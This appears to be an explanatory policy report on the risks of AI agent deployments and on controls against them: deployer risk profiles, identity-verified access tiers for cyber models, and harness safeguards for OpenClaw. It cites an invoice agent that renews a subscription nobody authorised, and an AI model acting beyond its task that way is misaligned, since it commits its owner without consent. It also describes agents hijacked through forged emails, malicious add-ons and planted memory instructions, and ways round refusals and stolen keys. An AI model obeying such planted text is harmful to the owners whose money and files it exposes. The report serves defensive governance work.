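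The hospital is the most respectable of the four deployers, but it has the highest expected harm because it answers important questions from many people. It is also the easiest to hold responsible. The formula has no separate term for accountability because accountability works indirectly, by making deployers more careful and by determining who bears the loss.

A weaker model would make the security tester's agent safer but useless for the job. The control therefore has to limit the agent's permissions, since expertise and good intentions did not prevent AISI's accident in July.

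The figure for the anonymous account is an average across very different deployers. In this example, 99 out of 100 such accounts belong to people who plan no harm, and the hundredth has an expected harm of $180,000. Finding out more about the deployer is therefore more valuable here than in the other cases. The average also depends on the share of malicious accounts, which is hard to know. If that share were 10%, the average would rise to $18,000, almost as high as the hospital's.

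Stating harms in dollars makes them easier to compare, but Nagaraj and Lee object that there is no defensible way to put a dollar value on an exposed customer record. A hospital that used a dollar total to decide how many wrong answers to tolerate would be making a moral judgement, and the calculation would hide it.

### What published schemes classify

Most published schemes classify agents or their uses and contain little about the deployer. When Singapore launched its framework in January 2026, it stressed that humans are ultimately accountable (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). In May, the regulator IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw in its *Case Study* (2026). The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), published the same month, contains an authorisation profile for companies to complete before an agent goes live.

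Researchers have developed other schemes. *ASTELD* compares agent platforms. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, by Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), helps organisations list the risks of their agents and choose controls. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, by Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), sorts agents into three risk tiers.

| Scheme | What it classifies | Main categories | Information about the deployer |
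|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA's framework | A use of an agent | Range of actions, autonomy, and factors such as data access and reversibility | Whether an outside company supplies or operates the agent |
| IMDA's OpenClaw case study | The setting | Personal or developer experiment, internal business use, public-facing use | Only what the setting implies |
| World Economic Forum's profile | One deployment | Seven sections, from purpose and permissions to monitoring and approvals | Names of the people responsible |
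| *ASTELD* | A platform | Architecture, security, tool integration, execution, autonomy, place of deployment | Typical user settings at most |
| Khoo and colleagues | An agent system | Components, design, capabilities | The organisation's circumstances, but not its intent |
| Liu and colleagues | An agent system | Twelve scores, including authority, reach and reversibility | Industry and region, which do not affect the score |

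This gap exists because most of these schemes help organisations assess their own agents, and an organisation rarely needs to ask whether it is malicious. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that Singapore's list of harms covers the results of an agent's malfunction. Khoo and colleagues likewise name three ways a system can fail: the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks. Their list omits a deployer who intends harm. The schemes can therefore help a hospital plan its own deployment but give a model provider little help in judging an anonymous customer.

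Singapore's three settings come closest to sorting deployers into groups. The retiree would fall under personal use and the hospital under public-facing use, where the regulator expects stronger safeguards. But a criminal working alone at home would also look like a personal user, so personal use doesn't indicate low risk.

The World Economic Forum's profile deals best with accountability. A company completes a separate profile for each deployment, even of the same agent, and both a deployment owner and a risk owner must approve it before the agent goes live. This works in a company that can assign the two jobs to different people, but a retiree would have to do both and approve their own decisions.

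You can learn little about a deployment from the product's name. *ASTELD* lists two levels of autonomy for OpenClaw, because it was designed to ask before each action but most users choose "allow always". The claim about its design is doubtful, since OpenClaw's own documentation describes running commands without approval as the standard setup. Either way, users can run the same program under close supervision or with none.

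Liu and colleagues rate an agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts it in the highest tier. This is sensible because an average can hide one serious risk. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but still counts as high-risk because it handles regulated data.

The ratings are less reliable. Liu and colleagues describe commerce agents as systems that carry out purchases and payments, yet they give their example agent a 1 for authority, which they define as "read-only or advisory". They define a 3 as full authority to execute transactions. They acknowledge that scoring is subjective, and a 3 here would move the agent from medium to high risk.

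A company can also classify individual actions, giving the same agent a lot of freedom for some tasks and very little for others. IMDA's framework describes how Dayos, an automation company, rated each type of internal IT request by its severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the solution. The remaining 10% includes security changes, which are severe and hard to reverse.

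### What anyone can observe before harm occurs

Outsiders normally don't see a deployer's whole profile. A model provider sees the agent's requests and how the customer pays, but may not know which accounts the agent can change. The harness stores those permissions, but if the deployer hosts it, they stay on the deployer's machine. If the model also runs there, the requests stay there too.

Reach is the easiest part to check in advance because it consists mostly of settings. Contracts, payment details and identity checks give some evidence of accountability, though these checks are sometimes wrong. Evidence of competence is indirect. A disabled sandbox or an open gateway is better evidence of how someone manages an agent than their job title. There may be no evidence of intent until the first harmful request, and even then it may be missing, because IMDA points out that OpenClaw by default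 keeps its logs in a temporary folder that the computer clears at every restart.

A provider could try to infer more about a deployer from conversations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, cites evidence that language models can infer a user's personality and occupation, and that information about a user can make a model's responses safer. It also warns that the same methods allow mass surveillance and can harm innocent people whom a system misjudges.

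Misjudgements are especially common when malicious users are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 accounts are malicious, and that a classifier flags 90 of them along with 5% of the 9,900 harmless accounts, or 495. About 85% of the accounts it flags are then harmless.

Software can judge the request instead of the person. *MetaPermit* (2026) describes access control in which a model labels how clear a user's intent is and whether the request is risky, for example because it could cause irreversible problems. "Clear my inbox" would probably be both ambiguous and risky, so the harness could ask what the person meant without knowing anything else about them.

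*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes comparing each request for access with the task the agent is allowed to do. A mail-sorting agent that requested access to a bank account would fail the comparison, whether it had made an error or been hijacked. The proposal still needs testing, and it would do little to stop a malicious deployer, because their agent would be doing the task they gave it.

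### How profiles go out of date

A profile describes a deployment as it was when assessed. If the retiree later connects an investment account, the severity of a hijack might rise from $10,000 to $100,000. That would raise the expected harm from $180 to $1,800, the same as for the anonymous account, even though neither the person nor the model had changed.

An agent can also gain permissions without anyone changing its settings. According to IMDA's case study, OpenClaw by default has the same privileges as the user account that installed it, so if an employee's account gains access to payroll files, the agent does too. Nagaraj and Lee advise counting permissions that an agent has but never uses, because an attacker can use them. A profile based only on the agent's past behaviour would miss unused permissions.

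Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme assesses risk at a single point in time, and they advise users to repeat the assessment when an agent's tools, capabilities or setting change. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls for reassessment whenever an agent's authority changes. The World Economic Forum goes further, requiring a company to record each material change and get new approval when the agent's scope or authority changes.

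These rules depend on somebody noticing the change. A company can assign an employee to watch for it, but a retiree who clicks "allow always" is unlikely to reassess the risk. For private users, the software would have to detect that the agent could now do more and ask again.

Information about the person also goes out of date. A verified security tester may change jobs, lose a client's permission or have their account stolen. A check at registration shows who opened the account, but someone else may be using it a year later.

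### Judging the deployment or the person

Judging the deployment is usually fairer than judging the deployer, because the deployer can do something about the result. If a provider considers an agent too risky to make payments, its owner can remove that permission and still use the agent to sort mail. A person the provider considers untrustworthy may never learn why. Mistakes also do less harm, since an unnecessary approval prompt takes a few seconds, while a wrongly closed account can interrupt someone's work for weeks.

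It is also likely to be more accurate for errors and hijacks, which depend heavily on what the agent reads, what it can change and how long it runs without review. An unrestricted agent can still be hijacked when the person deploying it is careful. Limiting an agent to reading a calendar leaves few ways for it to do serious damage, even if that person is careless.

Deliberate harm can be hard to identify from requests alone, because a security tester and a criminal can use the same agent and tools on the same kind of server, and their requests may look identical. The tester has the server owner's permission, but a provider can confirm this only by checking who the person is and what the owner has agreed to.

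An attacker's agent may also need very few permissions. It can break into a stranger's computer without access to private mail, bank accounts or company records, because the danger comes from the model's capability. Checking the deployer is therefore most justified when a model could seriously harm outsiders without access to any of the deployer's accounts. For everyday jobs such as sorting mail, the agent's permissions are a better guide to risk than the deployer's identity.

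## Controls on access to the model: identity checks and access tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic now check the identity of customers who want help with riskier cybersecurity work, because the companies can't tell a hired tester from a criminal by their requests alone. They place approved customers in an access tier, a level of model capability available only to users who meet set conditions.

Identity checks and access tiers mainly help screen out malicious users and hold users accountable. They do little to prevent accidents, which can happen during ordinary tasks that require no special access, such as sorting email.

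### One applicant's route through Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, launched as Trusted Access for Cyber, gives members models that refuse less security work. If a stranger reports a flaw in a free file-sharing program, the volunteer who maintains it may want a model to confirm the flaw and test a repair. ChatGPT may refuse because an attacker could use the same help.

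OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and to have an eligible paid plan. They must first turn on a setting called Advanced Account Security and register at least two sign-in methods. One must be a physical security key, a small device that people plug into a computer or tap against a phone. The setting switches off passwords and sign-in codes sent by text or email. Anyone who later loses every sign-in method and recovery key may never get the account back.

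Next, an outside company, Persona, checks the applicant's identity for OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The process includes a government ID, other know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and signals such as the security of the applicant's device. Passing doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely.

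If OpenAI approves the application, the volunteer joins Daybreak Blue, the tier for defensive work such as confirming flaws, analysing malware and checking repairs. Daybreak Red, which only organisations can apply for, adds penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), exploit development and models trained specially for security. Blue members get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but they still face the standard safeguards on the newest general models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra.

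An approved volunteer must switch Daybreak on before the approval takes effect. OpenAI keeps checking requests after that, and can still block or slow a request that looks high-risk, or send it to a different model. Members must also agree to test only systems that they own or have permission to test. A model cannot reliably confirm who owns a server, so this agreement mainly gives OpenAI grounds to act after a member breaks it.

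The volunteer can lose access by turning off the security setting, removing the hardware key or dropping the paid plan. After a security lapse, they have to repeat the identity check and reapply, and may be refused. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

In August 2026, OpenAI removed access from some individual members because of a fault in its verification process. One of them writes in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had been a member for more than a month, applied again as instructed, and were told they were ineligible. The thread shows only the users' side, and OpenAI may have had undisclosed reasons for the refusals. But OpenAI confirmed the fault and apologised, and at the time it allowed no retries or appeals. It now lets some applicants try again.

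### How OpenAI's programme grew

OpenAI started with a pilot on 5 February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that restrictions meant for attackers had also hindered legitimate work, because a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could serve attack or defence. The pilot let individuals verify their identity, and researchers who needed more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

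On 14 April OpenAI added more tiers and announced that it would expand access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer requests than GPT-5.4 and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it would be wrong to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that access should depend on objective criteria and automated checks. But OpenAI still chooses the criteria, and applicants can't find out which one they failed.

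By May, the same request could get different answers at different levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With Trusted Access, it builds the demonstration and a vulnerable practice server to run it on. If the user then asks to try the exploit on a live website, GPT-5.5 declines even with Trusted Access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the tool for the live site and tests it on a practice target.

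OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer cybersecurity requests than GPT-5.5, and did not intend to make it significantly more capable. Restricting access to it was therefore useful only to the extent that GPT-5.5's refusals were hard to bypass. An attacker who bypassed them would have had much the same ability without access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

In August OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers and a more capable security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of security requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. OpenAI probably tested the kind of request it reserves for Red. If the requests were typical of defenders' work, as TechRadar describes them, Blue would be nearly worthless to most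 defenders, yet OpenAI recommends it to them. The figures still suggest that an individual who needs help with the kind of request tested gains almost nothing from verification.

OpenAI also tightened its account security rules. In May it planned to require stronger sign-in from 1 June for individuals who used its most permissive models. It then announced that all individual members would need a hardware key from 1 September, and later extended the deadline for existing members to 1 October.

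The newest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a small number of approved customers would get it at first. Even organisations in Daybreak Red need separate approval. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, staff at Red organisations must sign in through a central company login, and GPT-6 Cyber by default accepts requests from other software only if they come from approved internet addresses.

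### Anthropic's narrower start

In April, Anthropic selected defenders from only about 40 organisations to receive Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*.

The two companies were closer than this remark suggests, because OpenAI also limited GPT-5.4-Cyber at first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. They differed more in how they treated unknown defenders, who could apply to OpenAI and start on a lower tier, whereas Anthropic chose who received Mythos Preview. Anthropic's other customers could use its *Cyber Use Case* form to request looser safeguards for legitimate work that its models had blocked. Limiting access to 40 chosen organisations does let a provider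 supervise each one closely and trace a leak more easily.

In June Anthropic released a similar model under two names. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the different safeguards on each. Claude Fable 5 went on general release, but the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered requests that touched certain topics. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes for harmless requests. Claude Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards lifted and went to Glasswing members.

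Anthropic then widened access to Mythos in stages. Bellan's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries* reported on the expansion in June. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers could use the model through a product called Claude Security, and soon through other companies' defence tools. In October, Anthropic opened Mythos to applicants in three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* sets out.

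| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals from some general models | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a hardware key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, with special security models | Separate approval and a central company login |
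| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | An identity or business check and a description of the work |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development | Proof of established testing work, and background checks |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | A detailed review together with the US government |

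An independent researcher on a paid plan can now apply for Mythos 5.2 with a photo ID and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, independent researchers could not apply for Mythos. OpenAI's programme was initially more open than Anthropic's, but OpenAI reserves its special security models for organisations. Anthropic isn't necessarily more permissive overall now, because a tier's name and membership don't show which requests the model will complete.

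Anthropic asks for much more evidence in the higher tiers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, describes its services publicly, employs two testers with certificates in offensive security, and supplies a recent test report, contract or client reference with private details removed. A criminal would find this evidence hard to fake, but a talented newcomer may not have it.

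Anthropic also considers where an organisation operates and whom it serves. It may refuse an organisation if its main business isn't defence, or if somebody could divert the capability or force the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants can reapply seven days after a refusal.

### Limits on outside harnesses

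Both companies limit the software through which members can use their special access, which matters to people who run OpenClaw or build their own harness. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its more permissive models on third-party platforms, because it can see less there about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

OpenAI now offers reduced refusals in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex, and through a programming interface called the Responses API. An approved organisation can connect its own software to this interface with an access key from a project reserved for internal security work. The organisation may not pass this access on to customers or other outsiders.

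Anthropic allows members to use an outside coding tool or app if that platform supports the programme and gives them an enrolment link, except for Specialized Access. Most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts models from several companies, can't yet join because Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety warnings, which Bedrock doesn't support.

Both companies' stated reasons therefore concern what they can see. Neither company bans outside harnesses altogether, but an agent like OpenClaw makes it easy to break the rule against sharing access. If a verified tester connected one to a group chat, everyone who could message the agent could use the model under the tester's looser safeguards. An outsider who hijacked the agent with a hostile email might be able to do the same. All these requests would arrive with the same access key, so the identity check could not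 distinguish them.

### The proposals behind tiered access

Wybitul (2025) set out the reasoning in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, before OpenAI launched its programme. His example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The answer is useful in ordinary research but could also contribute to a weapon. A provider that refuses such questions turns away scientists, but if it answers them, an attacker can split a clearly harmful question into many harmless-looking ones. The provider can't tell scientists from attackers by what they write in the chat, because an attacker can invent a convincing story.

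Wybitul proposes controlling access with evidence from outside the conversation. Experts would sort sensitive knowledge into categories and decide what proof each one requires. In biology, basic knowledge might be open to all, gene-editing protocols might require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins might require a biosafety certificate. A classifier would then check each answer the model produced. If the user lacked the right proof, the system could refuse, ask them to get verified, or record the exchange for review.

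The argument for identity verification is strongest for questions that a provider already refuses, because verification gives legitimate users a new option and they lose nothing by ignoring it. The argument is weaker for questions that anyone can ask today, because honest users would face an extra step. Wybitul estimates that this burden would be small. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries, and existing identity services charge less than $2 per user.

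The word "solve" in the title of Wybitul's paper is too strong. Wybitul calls the framework a high-level proposal and acknowledges that nobody has tested the classifiers for this purpose. The danger also depends on what somebody intends, which a certificate of training doesn't show. Google DeepMind's 2025 account of its safety approach is more cautious, listing access restrictions as one of several defences against misuse.

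OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that defenders should get powerful models before attackers do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a limited time to strengthen protections before advanced attack capabilities become widely available. If a software company finds and repairs a flaw first, an attacker who later gets an equally good model can't use that flaw against anyone who has installed the repair. Because one repair can protect millions of computers, early access for a few dozen well-chosen organisations could help far more people than those given access.

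This argument supports early access, as with Mythos Preview. Daybreak Blue instead gives defenders fuller access to models that everyone can use, which helps them by reducing refusals and speeding up their work. The case for early access also depends on how quickly repairs reach people. A small business that never updates its software gains nothing when someone else repairs a flaw, and the update can show attackers where the flaw is.

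### How many people a good check gets wrong

As with the classifier in the previous section, most of the people an identity check stops will be legitimate if malicious applicants are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 100,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check refuses 90% of them and 2% of everyone else. It would refuse 90 malicious applicants and 1,998 legitimate ones.

| | Malicious | Legitimate | Total |
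|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Approved | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |

About 96% of the people refused are legitimate (1,998 of 2,088), so a refusal is very weak evidence that a person is dangerous. The check also lets in 10 malicious people, but it is still useful because it cuts the malicious share from 1 in 1,000 applicants to about 1 in 9,800 members.

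Appeals would reduce wrongful refusals but would also let in more malicious people. Suppose a second review approves 90% of the legitimate people who were refused and mistakenly approves 10% of the malicious ones. It would restore access to about 1,800 legitimate people and admit 9 more malicious ones, bringing the number of malicious people with access to 19.

Using the previous section's invented figure of $180,000 in expected harm per malicious account, the nine extra malicious accounts would cost $1.62 million, or about $900 for each legitimate person restored. Appeals are then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal costs a defender more than $900 plus the price of the review. It could easily cost that much for a professional who needs the model for daily work. On these numbers, OpenAI's refusal to hear appeals in August was too strict, but that conclusion would change if malicious applicants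 were more common or did more damage.

The 90% figure may also be optimistic. Criminals who apply for verified access know that the provider will examine them, so they are likely to prepare better than the average malicious user. They may have someone with a clean record apply, or use an account that has already passed the check.

### Downloadable models and stolen accounts

An attacker can avoid identity checks by downloading an open-weight model. OpenAI predicted in February that many models with strong cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. The counterargument is that restrictions still delay attackers by about half a year, given the current gap in cyberattack skill between open-weight and restricted models.

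That reply gets weaker as each capability gets older. Once attackers can download an equally good model, restricting the old one still burdens defenders but hardly hinders attackers. Providers should therefore loosen their rules for a capability as open models catch up. OpenAI's Blue tier partly fits this approach, since it relaxes safeguards on some earlier models but keeps them on the latest.

A criminal who needs the best closed model can try to borrow, buy or steal a verified account. OpenAI's hardware keys address theft. Each key answers a challenge at login using a secret that never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't copy the secret as it could a password. The keys don't protect against a member who lends one to a friend, or against an intruder who controls a computer that is already signed in. OpenAI can deactivate accounts for improper sharing, but only if it detects the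 sharing.

Programs usually connect to the model with an access key, which works without any physical device. The activist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys for a month. Anthropic requires organisations in its verification programme to replace these keys at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random moment would then work for three and a half days on average, so a month-long campaign would need about nine thefts instead of one. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys.

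### Privacy and the defenders left out

Identity checks link a person's real name to everything they ask the model. Wybitul warns that this creates risks of surveillance and leaks, and both risks are greater for security work. A defender's conversations may describe unpatched flaws, so anyone who stole the provider's records could learn where to attack.

Anthropic nevertheless requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can detect misuse. In the example above, monitoring is the main protection left against the 10 malicious people who passed the check. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, and some organisations already have exemptions. Independent researchers have neither option, so they must trust the provider with their data or give up access.

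Verification is also hardest for small defenders. A large company can assign an employee to gather certificates and set up logins, but the volunteer from the earlier example has to do it alone. Agents have made small charities and local businesses more worthwhile to attack, and these organizations are the least likely to have a security team that could apply for access.

Providers have responded by funding defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Anthropic launched a $35 million fund in August to help secure open-source software. Since June, approved security companies have also been able to use OpenAI's models in the services they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). A small organisation such as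 a local hospital could therefore get some of the protection without applying, by hiring one of these companies.

Subsidies can't help people whom the rules exclude. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and Anthropic considers an organisation's legal and political surroundings. Wybitul notes that some professional certificates don't exist everywhere, and suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people manually in the meantime. Manual approval would be slow and let through some people an automated check would catch. But a researcher in a poorer country may be one of the few people looking for flaws in the software that local banks and hospitals use, and attackers can look for the same flaws without approval.

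## Controls in the agent software, its add-on stores and its hosting

An identity check controls who can use a model, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the user's mail, files and bank account. Those limits come from the agent software (the harness), the store that supplies its add-ons, and whoever runs the computer it works on. These limits are most useful against accidents and hijacks.

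Governments published advice on these limits in spring 2026. In April, six cybersecurity agencies, including CISA and the NSA in the United States, urged organisations to adopt agents carefully and set out best practices for securing them, according to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*. In May, IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) gave more specific advice on OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of Singaporean government agencies and companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent.

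### Paying an invoice without limits

Suppose the owner of a small design studio texts OpenClaw "pay the printer's invoice". The agent runs on her laptop with all the privileges of her user account and can use her email and bank account. It finds the printer's email, reads the attached invoice and sends $1,200. Usually this works and saves her ten minutes.

The same access also allows serious mistakes. Someone could forge an email to give the agent a new bank account for a printing company, or to make it attach client files to its reply. An add-on for reading PDFs could copy the user's saved passwords.

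The agent could also exceed its task without any outside interference. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that tries to renew a document-signing subscription that is about to lapse, so that it can keep processing invoices. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask first, and conventional payment software would stop because a renewal doesn't fit its rules.

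### The same invoice under Singapore's recommendations

IMDA advises individuals not to use the open-source version of OpenClaw for financial transactions. If the studio owner follows this advice, the agent finds the invoice, compares it with the order and prepares the payment, but she sends the money herself. IMDA's other recommendations limit what can go wrong before she pays.

She would first move the agent off her laptop to a separate device or a rented server, where a harmful add-on could reach a few invoices instead of all her work files. This is less convenient, because she would have to copy over any document she wants the agent to use. IMDA warns that a container may not be enough by itself, since it shares parts of the underlying system with everything else on the machine. IMDA also recommends sending the agent's outgoing connections through a proxy that controls and records which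 services it contacts. The agent must not be able to change the proxy, the logs or the kill switch.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The studio owner could have one agent for invoices and another for her calendar, neither with administrator rights. If somebody hijacked the invoice agent, they would get only the invoices. But an agent that can't read the rest of her mail can't take into account that she is disputing the printer's bill. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that agents become more interesting and more dangerous as people give them more access. IMDA calls this an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

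The agent should also have its own accounts, so that the owner can close them without losing hers. IMDA recommends that the agent never hold a real password. Instead, the agent sends each request with a placeholder, which a separate service replaces with a short-lived credential limited to a narrow purpose. A hijacked agent then has no lasting password to leak. However, an overnight job may fail when its credential expires, and few small businesses could set up such a service themselves. OpenAI adds that stopping an agent and cancelling its credentials are separate steps, because a credential already issued may still work after the agent stops, and cancelling it doesn't halt work in progress.

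Requiring approval before irreversible actions would catch many of the remaining errors. IMDA recommends it for payments, for deleting critical data and for messages sent on an organisation's behalf. The software should enforce the approval step, because a model can bypass or lose track of an instruction in its prompt. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) points out that a confirmation request is too late if it appears after the payment.

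They also warn that constant requests for approval tire users and lead them to consent without much thought. Docker's agent software shows the options designers have. Its strictest mode asks before every action, even reading a file. A balanced mode runs safe actions and asks about the rest. A mode for unattended work runs safe actions and refuses the rest without asking, unless the user has made an exception. The loosest mode allows almost everything.

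Fewer approval requests help only if each one contains enough information to judge it. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer the proposed effect and its destination as well as the name of the service. "Pay $1,200 to an account you have not used before" gives the studio owner a reason to phone the printer, while "Allow the banking tool?" does not. Rejecting a request also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as reading a confidential file before asking to send a reply.

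Logs help people find and repair harm, but they don't prevent it. They should record who ordered the task, what the agent did and what changed. The main drawback is the privacy risk, since a full record of what an agent read in someone's email is as sensitive as the mailbox itself. Logs are also much more common than ways to stop, reverse or challenge an agent's actions. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public papers and documents about agents and found clear descriptions of monitoring records in 37. Only six clearly described where a person could intervene, two described recovery clearly, and one clearly explained how an affected person could challenge an action.

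The sample favoured well-documented systems, and undisclosed controls may exist, so the counts don't measure how common each control is in practice. They are still consistent with the gym case, where the stranger's lost place appeared in Andrew's chat history but the stranger had no evident way to get it back.

Restarting an agent after a hijack may not be enough, because planted instructions can remain in its memory. IMDA therefore recommends restoring the whole system from a clean copy. It also advises users to test the limits they have set by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do. The studio owner could do this in a minute, without technical knowledge, by asking her agent to open a client file and checking that it fails.

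### Vetting add-ons

IMDA recommends add-ons with public source code, a known publisher and recent maintenance, and warns against any that request more access than their purpose requires. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the user's bank login. OpenClaw 2.0 shows where an add-on comes from before the user installs it, according to TechSpot. But a beginner may not recognise a trustworthy publisher and probably can't read the code, so the store has to do much of the checking.

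Automatic scanners disagree about which add-ons are dangerous. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* cites an analysis by Koc and colleagues, who compared three scanners on 67,453 submissions to ClawHub. More than 80% of the suspect add-ons were flagged by only one scanner, and just 0.69% were flagged by all three. This is partly because the scanners look for different things. VirusTotal mainly finds conventional malware, while SkillSpector assesses the meaning of an add-on's instructions.

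Because the three scanners disagree, the store will probably remove many harmless add-ons if it blocks everything that any of them flags. Blocking only what all three flag would let through more than 99% of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged as malicious. Human reviewers could check the disputed cases, but that would slow publication and cost money that a free project may not have.

An add-on can also change after it passes a check. OpenAI notes that a read-only connection may gain the ability to change data after an update, and recommends blocking the new ability until somebody reviews it. Combinations of add-ons need checking as well. An add-on that reads client files and another that sends messages may each be reasonable, but together they make it possible to send those files outside the organisation. OpenAI therefore prefers add-ons that an organisation maintains itself, which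 is safer but gives up much of the variety that attracted people to OpenClaw.

### What OpenClaw turns on by default

The table combines OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* with the project's main security page, as both stood in autumn 2026.

| Protection | Default on an ordinary installation |
|---|---|
| Only the same computer can reach the gateway | On, except in container images |
| No wider network access without authentication | On |
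| Pairing code for unknown senders | On for most chat channels |
| Orders only from approved group chats | On, but a few workplace channels trust every member |
| Sandbox | Off |
| Approval before running commands | Off |
| Messages confined to the current app or conversation | Off |

IMDA calls these defaults permissive, while OpenClaw calls them conservative. Both are partly right. The defaults would keep most strangers from giving orders to the studio owner's agent, but they do little to protect against a forged invoice in her mailbox.

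Some defaults have improved. Since August, the installer has blocked any set-up that would put OpenClaw on a network without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. The sandbox has to be turned on, but in its usual configuration, commands inside it have no network access and can't alter the underlying system. If a user asks for the sandbox on a machine that doesn't have one, the command fails instead of running unprotected.

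*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues that agents like OpenClaw are insecure by default because they combine untrusted input, autonomous action, add-ons and privileged access in a single loop. Turning on the sandbox would reduce the privileged access but leave the other three in place. In an early test of 47 attack scenarios, cited in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, OpenClaw's default defences succeeded only 17% of the time on average. Researchers chose those scenarios to be difficult, and the software has changed since.

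Claude Code users, like OpenClaw users, have to turn on the sandbox themselves. Claude Code's sandbox covers only commands run through the command line, not the agent's own file tools (Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*). Some commercial products come with more limits already set. In February, according to Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, ChatGPT Agent required approval before sending an email and blocked bank transfers, while OpenClaw enforced neither limit. ChatGPT Agent's block would have prevented the studio owner from losing money to a forged invoice that way, but it would also have kept her from paying legitimate invoices through the agent.

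### Why defaults matter more for beginners

An expert may change a bad default, but a beginner may not know the setting exists. In an invented example, 50% of experts and 5% of beginners turn on a sandbox that is off by default. If it were on by default, 80% of experts and 98% of beginners would leave it on.

| | Protected if the sandbox starts off | Protected if it starts on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
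| Experts | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| Beginners | 5% | 98% | 93 points |

The same change protects about three times as many beginners as experts in groups of equal size. The developers' choice of default therefore matters more as beginners become a larger share of deployers.

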